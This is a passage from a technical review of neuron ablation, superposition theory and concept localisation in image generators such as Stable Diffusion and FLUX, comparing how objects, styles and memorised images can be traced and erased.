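The overlap between ranges depends heavily on the model and the labels, though Haider and colleagues describe it as limited. In BERT, another early language model, the ranges overlapped by less than a quarter in 86 percent of the pairwise comparisons for 14 categories of encyclopedia article. In Llama-3.2-3B, a more recent model, they overlapped by more than half in 76 percent of the comparisons for emotions.

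The main experiment zeroed half of the neurons in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 and 30 percent in Llama, either completely or only within the target's range. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the target label and for the other labels.

| Model and texts | Target, whole neurons | Target, range only | Others, whole neurons | Others, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
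| GPT-2, news | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | −73.5 | −73.7 | −10.3 | −4.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama, news | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | −79.5 | −79.7 | −69.6 | −59.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

Restricting the intervention to a range removed the target about as well as zeroing whole neurons and did less harm to the other labels, though the harm in Llama remained severe. The exception was news in GPT-2, where the model's confidence in the other labels fell by 22.3 points with ranges and by 16.3 with whole neurons. In BERT, even zeroing half the layer's neurons lowered accuracy on the target encyclopedia category by only 2.8 points.

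Llama's general abilities also suffered less when the intervention targeted ranges instead of whole neurons. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 7.0 on Wikipedia articles before any intervention. Zeroing whole neurons raised it to between 11.6 and 12.8, but zeroing ranges raised it only to about 8. Replacing whole neurons with a mean activation was worse than zeroing them, adding 7.4 to 8.8 points, but mean replacement within a range added less than 0.7.

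These results show that a neuron's activation level helps to distinguish labels, but not that the neuron represents something different in each activation range. The next layer receives a single number and multiplies it by the same weights whether the text is about sports or business, so the neuron may represent one feature that is stronger for one topic than for the other.

The method may also be harder to apply to an image generator. Each text in these experiments had one label, and the interventions were near the end of the network, where concepts are easiest to separate. In GPT-2, the ranges overlapped substantially in the early layers and began to separate around the fifth or sixth of its 12 layers. A unit in Stable Diffusion has a separate activation at each position and denoising step, and a prompt such as "a dog on a boat" involves two concepts at once. Removing the dog would require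 zeroing the unit where the dog is and leaving it unchanged where the boat is, which is possible only if the two ranges differ within the same picture.

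## Theory of why one neuron carries several concepts

Measurements of overlap show that concepts share neurons, but not why. Researchers have mostly looked for the reason in networks small enough for every feature to be known in advance. A feature is a property of the input, such as a floppy ear, and its direction is the pattern of activations it adds to a layer. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built small networks in which this happens and worked out when it benefits the network.

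### Storing more features than there are neurons

Their simplest network takes a list x of n feature values, compresses it into m neurons, where m is smaller than n, and tries to reconstruct the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Column i of W is the direction of feature i, and the same column is used to read the feature back. If two directions are at right angles, neither feature affects the readout of the other. But m neurons allow only m directions at right angles to each other. With more than m features, some directions overlap and a readout picks up part of another feature, which is called interference.

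Training minimises the squared errors, each weighted by its feature's importance. Elhage and colleagues also varied sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent from a given input.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with two features and one neuron to show why storing both features in the same neuron can reduce error. Each feature independently has the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If the network reserves the neuron for one feature and ignores the other, the average squared error is p. The network can instead store one feature as +1 and the other as −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂, and recover them with ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This fails only when both features are present and cancel out, so the average error is 2p². Sharing the neuron therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. If p is 0.05, it reduces the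 error from 0.05 to 0.005. The ReLU is essential because a purely linear readout misses at least half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues saw the same trade-off with five features of unequal importance and two neurons. When every feature was always present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and did not represent the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it represented four, in two opposite pairs. At 90 percent, it represented all five, in a pentagon. In larger networks, sharing began with the less important features and reached the most important ones last.

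### From single-feature neurons to shared ones

Nothing in the network above makes its features line up with its neurons. Rotating all the directions together leaves the output unchanged, since (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW for any rotation O. An activation function on the hidden layer removes this freedom, because it acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues call the result a privileged basis.

They added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. For each setting they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest error.

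| Chance that a feature is present | Neurons with one feature | Shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | None |
| 20–50% | 3 | 2, for three features |
| 15% | 2 | 3, for five features |
| 12% | 1 | 4, for six features |
| 5–8% | None | 5, for eight features |
| 4% or less | None | 5, with a different pair of neurons for each feature |

The same shift happened in a network that computed the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. When each feature was present 30 percent of the time, every neuron served one feature. At 10 percent, a few neurons were slightly shared, and at 0.1 percent, all were heavily shared. At frequencies in between, the layer contained both single-feature and shared neurons, as the layers of real image classifiers do.

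Some neurons in that network had very unequal input weights for their features. In a typical case, the weights were 2 for one feature and −½ for another, and the neuron's output weights, ½ and 2, restored both to full strength. Ranking neurons by activity would link this neuron to the first feature but miss the second, although the second may depend on the neuron just as much.

### An example with five features and two neurons

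In the pentagon, zeroing one neuron can affect five concepts in three different ways. The numbers below illustrate the geometry and do not come from a trained network. The five features are spaced 72 degrees apart. A feature at angle θ with strength 1 produces the activations (cos θ, sin θ) in the two neurons. Reading it along its own direction gives cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. Setting neuron 1 to zero leaves only sin²θ.

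| Feature | θ | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Left after zeroing neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| C | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| D | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 | 0.35 |
| E | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.90 |

The ablation removes A, badly damages C and D, and barely affects B and E. An experimenter who used only B and E as controls would conclude that neuron 1 carried almost nothing besides A. Zeroing neuron 2 instead would leave A intact, C and D at 0.65, and B and E at 0.10.

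Zeroing can also make the network represent one concept as another. Before zeroing, an input containing only C gives a readout of 1 for C and 0.31 for B. Afterwards, the readout is 0.35 for C and 0.56 for B.

### What remains after zeroing any set of neurons

The same calculation works for any number of neurons. Let d be the direction of a feature, scaled to length 1, with component dᵢ on neuron i. A feature of strength x produces the activations x·d, and reading them along d gives x·Σdᵢ² = x. After zeroing a set of neurons S, the fraction left is

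1 − Σ dᵢ², summed over the neurons in S

Suppose, again as an illustration, that 14 neurons hold 90 percent of the squared length of d. Zeroing them leaves 0.10 of the feature. If the feature were instead spread equally over 1,000 neurons, each would hold 0.001 of the squared length. Zeroing 14 would then leave 0.986 of the feature, and reaching 0.10 would require zeroing 900. The idea that a concept could be distributed across many units is much older than superposition. Barez and colleagues recount that Hinton and co-authors were discussing it in 1986.

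The rule applies to every feature in the layer, so it also predicts damage to concepts other than the target. If n features are spread as evenly as those in the pentagon, their squared components on any one neuron add up to n/m. In the pentagon this is 5/2, so zeroing neuron 1 removes 1 from A and a total of 1.5 from the other four features. With ten features per neuron, zeroing a neuron would remove a total of 10, at most 1 of it from the target. The more features a layer has per neuron, the more of the damage must fall on other concepts, whichever neuron is zeroed.

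All this assumes a single layer, a linear readout along the feature's own direction, and no other part of the network that could supply the feature. A nonlinear readout can change the outcome considerably. Trained pentagons have a slight negative bias that suppresses interference. Suppose the bias is −0.31, just enough to cancel the interference from A in B and E. An intact feature then reads 0.69. After neuron 1 is zeroed, B and E read 0.60, or 86 percent of that, but C and D read only 0.04, so the ablation has effectively removed three features instead of one. A later layer that responded fully to any linear readout above 0.3 would instead restore C and D to full strength. A feature that keeps 0.986 of its readout would probably survive in either case.

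The next layer may also read the feature along a direction v that differs from d. The fraction left is then

1 − (Σ vᵢdᵢ over S) / (Σ vᵢdᵢ over all neurons)

and some of the terms can be negative, so zeroing a neuron can strengthen the feature. When v equals d, every term is a square and zeroing can only weaken it. Nguyen and colleagues made Stable Diffusion produce more recognisable chain saws by zeroing weights, so the simplest form of the rule probably does not hold there.

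### Which features have to share

Superposition treats sharing as the result of a shortage of neurons. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned this into a theory of how a network divides up its limited space. The capacity of feature i is

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is its direction and the sum runs over all features, including i. Capacity is 1 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and lower the more it overlaps with them. The capacities in a layer cannot add up to more than its number of neurons. In the pentagon each feature has 2/5, which makes two neurons in total.

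In the best allocation, all features that share space gain equally from a little more capacity. A feature that would gain more than this even with a full dimension gets one to itself, and a feature that would gain less even from its first bit of capacity gets none. Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares. With λ as the common rate of gain, v as a feature's importance and k as its kurtosis, which is high for features that are rarely present, the result is

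C = (k − 1)/(k − 3) · v/λ − 2/(k − 3)

cut off at 0 and 1. Take features that are present one time in eleven at a fixed strength, positive or negative, so that k = 11. Four of them, with importances of 1.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, compete for two neurons. At λ = 1 the capacities are 1, ½, ½ and 0, which adds up to two. The most important feature gets a dimension of its own, the middle two share one, and the network ignores the last. If k is 3 or less, features never share in this model.

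Rotating the whole layer does not change a feature's capacity. A feature with a capacity of 1 shares its direction with no other feature, but that direction may still involve hundreds of neurons. Capacity therefore helps predict interference between features, but not how many neurons one would have to zero to remove a feature.

### Sharing with neurons to spare

Neurons can respond to several features even when there is no shortage of neurons, because a rotation like the one in the AlexNet test mixes features across neurons. If two features start out aligned with one neuron each and are rotated by 45 degrees, zeroing either neuron leaves half of each feature. Shi and colleagues point out that this is not superposition, because the features' directions still do not overlap.

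This possibility is relevant to the dog experiment. In cross-attention, no activation function acts on the individual outputs of the query, key and value matrices. Within a head, rotating the queries and keys together leaves every matching score unchanged, and the values can also be rotated if the next matrix undoes the rotation. By the reasoning of Elhage and colleagues, there is no particular reason to expect features there to line up with neurons. Feed-forward layers do apply an activation function to each hidden neuron, which may help explain why pruning removed objects more cleanly in those layers.

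Chance at the start of training is another possible cause. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) showed that features can end up sharing a neuron even when the network has plenty of neurons, and called this incidental polysemanticity. Training starts from random weights, so each feature has one neuron that happens to respond to it slightly better than the rest. If training also favours sparse activations, that neuron gradually comes to represent the whole feature by itself. Sometimes the same neuron starts out best for two unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes. It may then end up at +1 for dogs and −1 for aeroplanes, and a ReLU keeps the two apart as long as they seldom appear together. If they often appeared together, the resulting errors would push the network to separate them during training.

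Ablation should have a different effect in this case. In the pentagon, features share neurons and are also spread across them, so zeroing one neuron removes only part of most features. After an accidental collision, each feature sits on a single neuron, so zeroing the neuron shared by dogs and aeroplanes removes both completely and leaves everything else intact. Either pattern could explain the damage from zeroing the Van Gogh neurons.

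### What happens in wider networks

Adding neurons to a layer need not reduce sharing if features are merely rotated. If the cause is a shortage of dimensions, however, sharing should decrease as the layer grows and stop once every feature worth representing has its own dimension. In the example with four features, a third neuron would be enough to end sharing, because the top three features would then have one dimension each and the network would still ignore the fourth.

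Accidental collisions also become less common as width increases, but they still occur when there are enough neurons for every feature. With n features and m neurons, the probability that the same neuron is initially the best one for two given features is 1/m, and in half of those cases the features have opposite signs. There are about n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of shared neurons is about n²/(4m). For 256 features, this is 64 in a layer of 256 neurons and 4 in a layer of 4,096. If a shortage of neurons were the only cause of sharing, there would be none in either layer. Simulations with 256 features came close to this estimate.

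The test is harder in practice because a wider network can also learn more features. Elhage and colleagues found that in a network with 30 neurons and 400 features to learn, doubling the neurons would double the number of features learned, leaving each neuron as crowded as before. If n grows in proportion to m, so does the estimate for collisions. Comparing a small and a large image generator would therefore show little unless one knew how many features each had learned.

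According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Pertl and colleagues found in 2025 that the overlap between features in graph neural networks, which process linked items, changed with width in distinct phases. This suggests that capacity matters, although the links between items also mixed features. In the small networks of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), changing the weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also altered the amount of superposition at every width shown.

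*Sparse Transformer* (2026) takes the test closer to real language models. It trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of a layer of 8,192 neurons, few of them active at once, from a model trained on ordinary text. The normalised error was only 0.078. A dense layer can thus approximate the outputs of a sparse layer eight times as wide, as the superposition account requires. To test whether neurons carry several concepts because the layer has too few of them or by chance, one could train dense layers of many widths, including some wider than the original, and count the shared neurons in each.

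Storing features is easier than computing with them, and the evidence on computing with them has changed. Shi and colleagues describe how Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. The network had a lower error than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. In 2026, Bhagat and colleagues traced the advantage to an unintended linear mixture of the features in the task, and removing the mixture eliminated it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained networks on the task without the mixture. With squared error, the network computed the ReLU for half the features and ignored the others. With higher powers of the error, which penalize a few large mistakes more than many small ones, it computed the ReLU for all 100. Under the fourth power, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each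 neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features.

Both cases had the same width, so only the choice of error measure determined whether neurons were shared. The rule for zeroing gives a rough estimate of what ablation would do to the shared version. If a feature rests equally on six neurons, zeroing one of them leaves about 83 percent of the feature. Zeroing all six removes the feature entirely, but it also removes about 11 percent of the average other feature, nearly the same amount as zeroing six random neurons would.

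*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that measures of superposition in language models confuse shared concepts with shared words. A neuron active for both river banks and savings banks, for example, may only be responding to the word "bank". In text-to-image models, the same confusion could affect any search for concept neurons that compares prompts. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much shortage, rotation and training noise each contribute to concept sharing in trained networks.

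### Multiplexing and mixed selectivity in the brain

Mansi and colleagues describe shared neurons with the term multiplexing, which comes from telecommunications, where several signals travel along one line, for instance in alternating time slots. Neuroscientists borrowed the term for nerve cells that carry more than one signal, such as one in the rate of their spikes and another in the timing. An artificial neuron outputs only one number at a time, so it has no second channel of this kind. The closest parallel in a diffusion model would be a unit that contributes to one concept at early denoising steps and another at late ones. One could then remove the first concept by zeroing the unit only at the early steps.

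*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that the more usual term in neuroscience is mixed selectivity. It describes cells that respond to combinations of the variables in a task, and this mixing can be useful. Suppose a and b are each 0 or 1, and an animal has to act when exactly one of them is 1. If one cell encodes a and another encodes b, no single threshold on a weighted sum of the two can pick out those cases. Adding a third cell that fires only when both are 1 solves this, because the sum a + b − 2ab is 1 when the animal should act and 0 otherwise. Shi and colleagues describe measurements by Rigotti and colleagues (2013) in the prefrontal cortex that fit this account. In those measurements, nonlinear mixing let the population's activity vary in more independent ways, which makes it easier for a simple readout to classify combinations.

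Mixing can reduce accuracy when the task is to recover each variable separately. Orhan and Ma (2015) found that in their models it could do so more than a 50% cut in the strength of the cells' responses did. Superposition has a similar drawback, which is interference. But their models give every variable a value on every trial, whereas superposition relies on most features being absent most of the time.

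The analogy therefore holds in that one unit responds to several things, which makes them hard to read separately. But the reasons for the sharing differ, and so do the effects of losing a unit. Losing the third cell above would leave a and b readable and affect only the task that combines them, whereas zeroing a neuron in superposition weakens the individual features.

### Why dogs might be harder to remove than a style

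None of these theories by itself predicts that objects are spread over more neurons than styles. They deal with how often a feature occurs, how much it matters for the error, and which features occur together. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* found that toy networks represented frequent features better, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes rare features as the natural candidates for superposition. Dogs are presumably much more common in training pictures than paintings by Van Gogh, so one would expect "dog" to have a cleaner direction, with less interference from other concepts, but it would not necessarily use fewer neurons.

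The theories also describe single features, but a concept that people can name may consist of many. "Dog" could involve separate features for fur, snouts, ears and dozens of breeds, each with its own direction. After the neurons behind a few of these features are zeroed, the network might still be able to draw a dog. It might still reproduce Van Gogh's style for the same reason, since that style could involve separate features for brushwork, colours and favourite subjects. The theories give no way to count the features in either concept beforehand.

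The theory is more specific about which concepts should be damaged together. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks tended to put features that never occur together in opposite directions, and features that often occur together at right angles. When space was short, however, the networks placed correlated features side by side or merged them. Removing one concept should therefore often damage others that rarely appear with it. A realistic portrait of a man fits that description when the target is Van Gogh's style. The flowers and trees that were damaged when Mansi and colleagues fine-tuned the style away do not, though fine-tuning changes weights differently from zeroing.

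One could test whether objects are spread across more neurons than styles by estimating the directions of many styles and objects in the same layer, then counting how many neurons are needed to account for 90 percent of each direction's squared length.

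## Tracing where an image generator holds a concept

Stable Diffusion still drew dogs without 14 of its neurons, so Mansi and colleagues concluded that the rest of the information about dogs was spread across the network. Ablation is a poor test of that idea because it shows how a network performs without some part but doesn't show what the other parts contain. In causal tracing, the experimenter instead corrupts the information about the dog, then restores it in one place at a time and checks whether the dog returns.

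### Corrupting the prompt and restoring one layer

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted the method from research on language models and applied it to Stable Diffusion. It compares three runs:

- In the clean run, the model draws "a photo of a dog in a park", and the computer keeps the activations of every layer.
- In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embedding of "dog", the list of numbers that represents the word. The picture no longer shows a dog.
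- In the restored run, the word stays corrupted, but the experimenter overwrites the activations of one layer with those from the clean run, at every denoising step.

If C is a picture's CLIP score against the original caption, the effect of layer i is

effect(i) = |C(picture with layer i restored) − C(corrupted picture)|

The corrupted picture is the same for every layer, so only the first term affects their ranking. To set a threshold score, people looked at the results for ten prompts of each kind and marked the layers that had brought the concept back. The lowest average score among those layers became the threshold for all other prompts.

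Tracing tests whether a layer is sufficient, and zeroing tests whether it is necessary. Suppose a concept depends on two components with strengths a and b, each 1 when intact and 0 when zeroed or corrupted:

| How the components combine | Strength of the concept | After zeroing one | After corrupting both and restoring one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | 1 | 1 |
| Both are needed | a · b | 0 | 0 |
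| Each supplies half | (a + b)/2 | ½ | ½ |

Tracing finds redundant components that zeroing one component at a time misses. Zeroing is still useful for finding components that work only together, because tracing misses them. If 1,000 components each supply a thousandth of the concept, neither test finds any of them. This last case is the closest to what Mansi and colleagues had in mind, and in a tracing experiment, restoring any one component would fail to bring back the dog.

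Restoration that succeeds at many layers is harder to interpret, because the network may hold several copies of the information or pass a single copy from layer to layer. If one layer passes information about the dog to a second, and the second passes it to a third, restoring any of the three brings the dog back. Yet zeroing any one of them would block the information, because it has no other route.

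### Objects, styles, colours and actions

Basu and colleagues counted 70 layers in the U-Net and traced four kinds of concept through all of them. They left out viewpoints and numbers of objects because the intact model often got these wrong.

| Kind of concept | Captions | A layer that restored it |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, such as a vase in a room | 168 | A residual layer in the half that shrinks the grid |
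| Styles, such as a town by Monet | 560 | The first self-attention layer |
| Colours, such as a blue car | 560 | A feed-forward layer in the same half |
| Actions, such as a tiger running | 56 | The cross-attention layer in the middle |

Several layers could bring back each kind of concept, most of them in the half of the U-Net that enlarges the grid again. The layers varied with the kind of concept. The first self-attention layer brought back styles but none of the other three kinds, and the middle cross-attention layer brought back only actions. The other cross-attention layers did little, and much of the effect came from residual and self-attention layers. Basu and colleagues concluded that the U-Net spreads its knowledge across layers, in a different pattern for each kind of concept.

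This conclusion calls for caution because, by the thirtieth denoising step, the clean run's latent already contains most of a dog. Copying a residual layer's activations from that run may therefore copy information about the partly formed dog, whether or not the layer's own weights have anything to do with dogs. Cross-attention layers mainly carry information from the prompt, so copying their activations would transfer less of the picture. In a further test, Basu and colleagues added noise to the embedding of the whole prompt, and restoring certain layers still brought back something close to the original picture. They took this to mean that the right activations can bypass the prompt completely. It also means that tracing finds where information about the picture passes through the model, which need not be where the model stores it.

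The restoration covered every step, so the results also don't show when an object or a style is determined. One could restore a layer only during the first ten steps, then only during the last ten, and compare objects with styles. If restoring the layer in the late steps brought back styles but not objects, neurons chosen for their early activity would work better for removing objects than styles.

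In the text encoder, by contrast, Basu and colleagues found only one place where a repair brought back all four kinds of concept, the first self-attention layer at the last word of the subject (for example, "Gogh" in "Van Gogh"). This may be partly because the corruption was introduced in the name itself. Later layers combine each word with the words before it, so once the corrupted name has affected the rest of the caption, repairing the name alone is not enough.

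The place was useful for editing all the same. The researchers replaced the layer's output matrix W′ with the matrix W that minimises

Σ ‖W·kᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ‖W − W′‖²

where kᵢ is the input that the matrix receives for a caption with the unwanted concept and vᵢ is the original output for a caption with a substitute. The second term keeps W close to W′. The solution is a formula, so an edit took less than a second. It removed both styles and objects, while the same edit in the encoder's other self-attention layers had no such effect. When the researchers removed 50 artists at once, the similarity between pictures and artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21. But the U-Net, which does the drawing, was the same afterwards as before. Only the information it received about the words had changed.

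### Giving a few layers a different prompt

Only some models have this single place in the text encoder. In a follow-up, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found it again in Stable Diffusion 2.1 but not in the larger SD-XL, which uses two text encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses a different type of encoder. The U-Nets also differed. Only about 5 percent of the layers in SD-XL could restore a concept, and DeepFloyd had no strong candidates.

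They therefore changed the experiment so that most of the cross-attention layers receive the full prompt, "a house in the style of Van Gogh", but a few neighbouring layers receive one that doesn't name the painter. If the style disappears, it depended on those layers receiving the painter's name. With M cross-attention layers and groups of m neighbours, there are M − m + 1 groups to try, or 16 − 2 + 1 = 15 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The group that most lowers the CLIP score for the original prompt counts as the location of the concept.

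| Model | Cross-attention layers | Location of styles | Location of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 2 layers, from layer 8 | 2 layers, from layer 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 3 layers, from layer 8 | 3 layers, from layer 8 |
| SD-XL | 70 | 3 layers, from layer 45 | 5 layers, from layer 15 |

In DeepFloyd, the layers that held a concept depended on the prompt. For example, Van Gogh's style started at layer 12 and Monet's at layer 16.

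The first study found cross-attention mostly unimportant, while the second found that two cross-attention layers control a concept. These findings can both be true if the concept needs those layers as well as others, as in the second row of the table of combinations. Restoring one cross-attention layer would then not be enough to bring back Van Gogh's style, but withholding his name from two of them would be enough to remove it. "Distributed" in the first study describes what it takes to restore a concept, and "localised" in the second describes what it takes to remove one.

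The swap also gives the chosen layers an alternative, so it does more than remove information. For objects, the alternatives were closely related to the originals: a robot for R2-D2, a dog for Snoopy, a fish for Nemo and a dog for a cat. Turning Snoopy into another dog shows which layers carry the details that make him Snoopy, but little about how to remove the concept of a dog.

Basu and colleagues then examined individual neurons, in an experiment similar to the one on Van Gogh and dogs. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, they ranked the outputs of the key and value matrices in the layers they had located by how much their activations differed between prompts with and without an artist's name. Switching off 50 or 100 of the 1,280 neurons weakened the styles of six artists, including Van Gogh. Switching off more neurons weakened the style further but also made the pictures worse, which the researchers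 attributed to neurons that also carry other visual attributes.

This supports half of the result that Mansi and colleagues reported, the removal of a style along with some damage, using a clearly defined unit. The neuron experiment covered only styles, so it did not test the other half. The published scores compare the chosen neurons with the intact model and the prompt swap, but not with random neurons from the same layers.

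### Blocks in diffusion transformers

Many newer generators use a transformer, a stack of similar blocks, instead of a U-Net. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) looked for where concepts are held in three of these generators: PixArt-α (28 blocks), FLUX (57) and SANA (10). Their prompts covered artistic styles, celebrities, copyrighted characters, famous places, animals and unsafe content.

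They first measured how much a word adds to each patch of the picture in a given block. For word j and patch i, the contribution is

‖ Σ over heads of (attention of patch i to word j) × (value of word j) × (output matrix) ‖

This is a better measure than attention alone, because a word can receive plenty of attention and still contribute little if its value vector is short. Averaging over patches, prompts and random seeds gives each block a score for a concept such as Batman. The researchers then gave the K highest-scoring blocks a neutral prompt, "a character walking through a desert", and gave the others the original, "the Batman walking through a desert". FLUX updates its representation of the text from block to block, so for that model they ran both prompts and copied the neutral prompt's representations into the chosen blocks.

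SANA concentrated most kinds of concept in a narrow set of blocks, whereas PixArt-α spread them more evenly, though some of its blocks recurred. In FLUX, giving the highest-scoring blocks neutral prompts removed characters, places and celebrities much more effectively than animals, as judged by a model that answers questions about pictures. Zarei and colleagues inferred that FLUX encodes animals more diffusely.

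This comes closest to supporting the idea that the concept of a dog is unusually spread out in the model, but the neutral prompt may favour that outcome. A model told to draw "an animal" could easily draw one of the 40 animals on the list, especially a common one, whereas "a character" seldom produces Batman. Some animals might therefore remain in the pictures even if the chosen blocks had held all the information specific to them. A control would count how often each concept appears when every block receives the neutral prompt.

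The ranking of blocks is also imperfect. In PixArt-α, Zarei and colleagues compared their six highest-scoring blocks with the best run of six consecutive blocks. They found that run by trying all 28 possibilities, including runs that wrap around from the last block to the first. The consecutive blocks lowered the style score from 0.848 to 0.767, while the highest-scoring blocks lowered it only to 0.778. A method that misses the best blocks will need more blocks to get the same effect, which makes a concept look more spread out than it is.

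The locations were still good enough for erasure by fine-tuning. Training only 5 of the 28 blocks removed an artist's style about as well as training the whole model, and did less damage to other concepts.

### Do objects occupy more of the network than styles?

If objects were more distributed across layers than styles, changing the prompt in a few layers should affect styles more. In a 2024 study, Basu and colleagues asked five people to compare 132 pairs of pictures from four models, made before and after this change. The raters scored each pair from 1, if the concept was unchanged, to 5, if it was gone or fully replaced.

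| Rating | Styles | Objects | Facts, such as who is the British monarch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 90.3% | 92.2% | 100% |
| 4 or more | 37.5% | 62.2% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 13.9% | 39.4% | 59.2% |

Here objects changed more completely than styles, the opposite of what the dog result suggests. The comparison is rough because it involved only three objects (a cat, Snoopy and Nemo), and because raters judged whether styles had decreased but judged objects on whether they had been modified, which is easier to achieve.

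Other figures from the same study support the opposite conclusion. In SD-XL, objects needed a group of five layers and styles a group of three. When the researchers permanently edited the weights of the located layers, the score for how well pictures matched ordinary prompts fell from 30.04 to 29.99 after a style edit and to 29.40 after an object edit. Both drops are small, but the second is more than ten times the first. The object edits also tended to change only some of the object's characteristics.

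Differences within one kind of concept can be just as large. In PixArt-α, Zarei and colleagues had to use neutral prompts in six to eight of the 28 blocks to remove Picasso's style, but in about 12 to remove Van Gogh's. Four blocks were enough for around 80 percent of the artists. Van Gogh's style is therefore among the more distributed in that model, so it is an odd example of a concept that a handful of neurons can hold. Zarei and colleagues scored styles and animals with different measures, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

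None of these experiments shows that objects in general are more distributed than styles. They also measure spread across layers, while the dog experiment measured spread across neurons. A concept can sit in a single layer but involve all of its neurons, or depend on one neuron in each of 20 layers. A fair comparison of objects and styles would need to withhold both from the same number of layers in the same model, use equally broad substitutes, and then repeat the test with neurons.

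### The dispute over memorised images

A similar dispute about memorised training images has gone further. A memorised image is a narrower target than any object or style. Removing one means that the model still draws cars but no longer produces a near-exact copy of one photograph of a car. If anything has a compact location in the network, one would expect it to be a single picture.

*Finding NeMo* concluded that this was often so. The researchers worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and searched the outputs of the value matrices in cross-attention. They exploited the fact that a memorised prompt pulls the model in nearly the same direction whatever the starting noise, which is visible from the very first denoising step. For these images, then, much is decided at once. The search had two stages:

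- Switch off neurons whose activation for the prompt is far from normal, starting with those at least five standard deviations away, and lower the limit until different starting noises no longer lead in the same direction.
- Switch the neurons back on one by one, and drop from the set any neuron whose return does not bring the memorisation back.

Usually a few neurons remained, and in many cases only one. This is partly because the second stage discards every neuron that contributes without being needed, so the final count is the number of neurons one has to switch off to block a particular prompt. The researchers wrote that these neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the U-Net then carry it out.

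All five later worked on *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025), which argued against the idea that memorisation is local. It reported that models pruned in this way, or with the score that *ConceptPrune* uses, could still produce the memorised images from other inputs. The team therefore compared 100 different inputs that lead to one image, in three ways, to test whether they use the same parts of the network.

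In the first comparison, the text embeddings that produced the image were at least as far apart as random embeddings. If the image had one location in the embedding space, they should have been close together.

For the second, the researchers fed all 100 inputs to the model with the same starting noise and calculated the average distance between the activations in each layer. For comparison, they did the same with 100 prompts that each lead to a different memorised image. The distances were about the same in both cases, though slightly smaller for the single image in the feed-forward layers.

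The third comparison measured the agreement between two inputs as the Jaccard similarity of the sets of weights that a pruning method would select for them. With the *ConceptPrune* score, the similarity stayed below 0.6 in most layers. With the method from *Finding NeMo*, it was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the others. These higher values mean little, because the method selected nothing in three of the seven layers, and the researchers counted two empty selections as perfect agreement. For both methods, two inputs for the same image agreed about as much as two prompts for different images.

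This is strong evidence that pruning for one prompt does not identify the weights behind an image, but it is weaker evidence about where the image is stored, because the activations come from the first denoising step. The 100 routes could start in different places and still meet later, in a part of the model that stores the image. Two other results suggest that the storage is spread widely through the model. Pruning 10 percent of the weights with the *ConceptPrune* score, instead of the usual 1 percent, removed the images but seriously damaged the model's other pictures. Fine-tuning all the weights removed nearly all of the images without such damage, while fine-tuning through small added matrices failed.

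Kowalczuk and colleagues insist that memorised images and concepts are different problems, so their findings don't transfer directly, but their method of checking does. The neurons for "dog" came from prompts that name the animal. One could test how stable this set is by repeating the search with "puppy", "terrier" and "the animal that barks", and measuring how far the results agree. Barez and colleagues note that transformers can process the same information redundantly in many components, depending on the input. If each wording selected different neurons, zeroing the first 14 would probably block one way of prompting the concept without removing the concept itself.

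### Blocking the prompt or lowering the likelihood of the concept

Whether the town is gone is the subject of *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, which distinguishes two ways in which erasure can work. A method can interfere with guidance, so that the prompt no longer steers the model towards the concept. Or it can lower the model's own likelihood of producing the concept, with or without a prompt. Bayes' rule separates the two. For a picture x and the prompt "dog",

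log p(x | dog) = log p(x) + log p(dog | x) + constant

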